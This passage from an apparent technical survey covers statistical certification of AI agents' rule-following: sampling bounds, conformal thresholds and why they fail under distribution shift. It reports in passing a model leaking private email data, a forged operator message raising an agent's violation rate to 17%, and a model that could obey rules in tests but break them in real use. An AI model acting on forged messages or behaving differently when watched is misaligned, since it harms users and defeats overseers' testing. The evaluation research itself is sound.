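A certificate also needs a precise description of the situations it covers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such descriptions. A program generates independent prompts from a specified distribution, the tester scores the responses, and a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the rate of good or bad behaviour. The paper reports, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to draw it out.

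A similar certificate for Yue's rule would need a distribution over inboxes, session lengths, summaries and user requests. The bound would apply to that distribution, so a tester could get an impressive result by including few emails that tempt the agent to delete anything.

Some methods reduce the uncertainty for one prompt without solving this problem. *BEAVER* (2025) explores a model's possible outputs and adds up their probabilities, which gives bounds that don't depend on random sampling. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities of those they find. Their sum is a lower bound on the risk, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

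### Setting a threshold from past examples

Conformal methods use calibration examples to decide how cautious a system should be. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation whenever a risk score exceeds a threshold, and making the threshold stricter never causes more failures. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states the rule. Choose the least cautious threshold for which

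$$\frac{\text{failures} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate. The expected failure rate on the next example is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may allow four failures. With a limit of 1%, it may allow none.

The calibration examples and the new example must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Sessions drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive turns of a single session usually aren't.

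For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the formula needs 99,999 clean examples, a third of the number needed for the 95% bound. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from one particular set can have a higher failure rate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the guarantee also averages over contexts. A system could meet a 1% limit overall while failing one unusual group of users much more often.

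Caution also has a cost that better calibration can't remove. If a model is wrong with probability $\mu$, then even a perfect filter that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them to meet the limit on the rest. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), models made errors on 46% of one task, so a 10% limit meant withholding at least 40% of the answers. An agent that often wants to break a rule would likewise have to ask for confirmation often.

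*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal methods to predict, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of outputs a model will produce before its first unsafe one. The bound is meant to hold for 90% of new prompts, and it came close to that rate in tests with Llama 3.2 1B. Repeated outputs may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

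The same approach could estimate how many turns an agent completes before its first violation, treating each whole session as one example. However, a user could not pick out the sessions with the longest predictions and expect 90% reliability for those. Davidov and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not hold under that kind of selection.

### When deployment differs from the tests

All these bounds assume that the tested system and its conditions stay the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists what must not change between certification and use: the generating model's weights, its method of choosing tokens, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts. Updating the model or rewording the system prompt therefore requires new tests.

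**New noise.** A small change in conditions can push the failure rate well above a strict limit. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves that the expected failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If one real session in ten is of a kind that never appeared in calibration, a 1% limit on the expected failure rate becomes 11%.

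Measured increases can be even larger. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds on science questions, then applied them to questions that invite common misconceptions. Without further calibration, all five models exceeded the 20% limit on the error rate, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Sessions that run for 50 turns without a failure give no statistical bound on the failure rate at turn 200. Extending the trend would also be risky, because compaction can remove a rule in a single step. Yue's weeks of testing on a small inbox had the same limitation.

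A failure rate measured on a random sample of ordinary text doesn't apply to text that an attacker has chosen to cause failures. Chen's 189 episodes with re-inserted policies had no violations. If they had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would have been 1.6%, yet a forged operator message raised the rate to 17%. Even if the low bound is correct for ordinary sessions, it doesn't protect against someone who can send the agent an email.

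A statistical bound from tests applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that could distinguish tests from real use might follow a rule in every test and break it in real use. Running 300,000 more tests of the same kind would tighten the bound without revealing the difference. Making the simulated inbox more realistic or placing test requests inside ordinary sessions can help make tests harder to recognise, but the bound would still depend on the model behaving the same way in real use.
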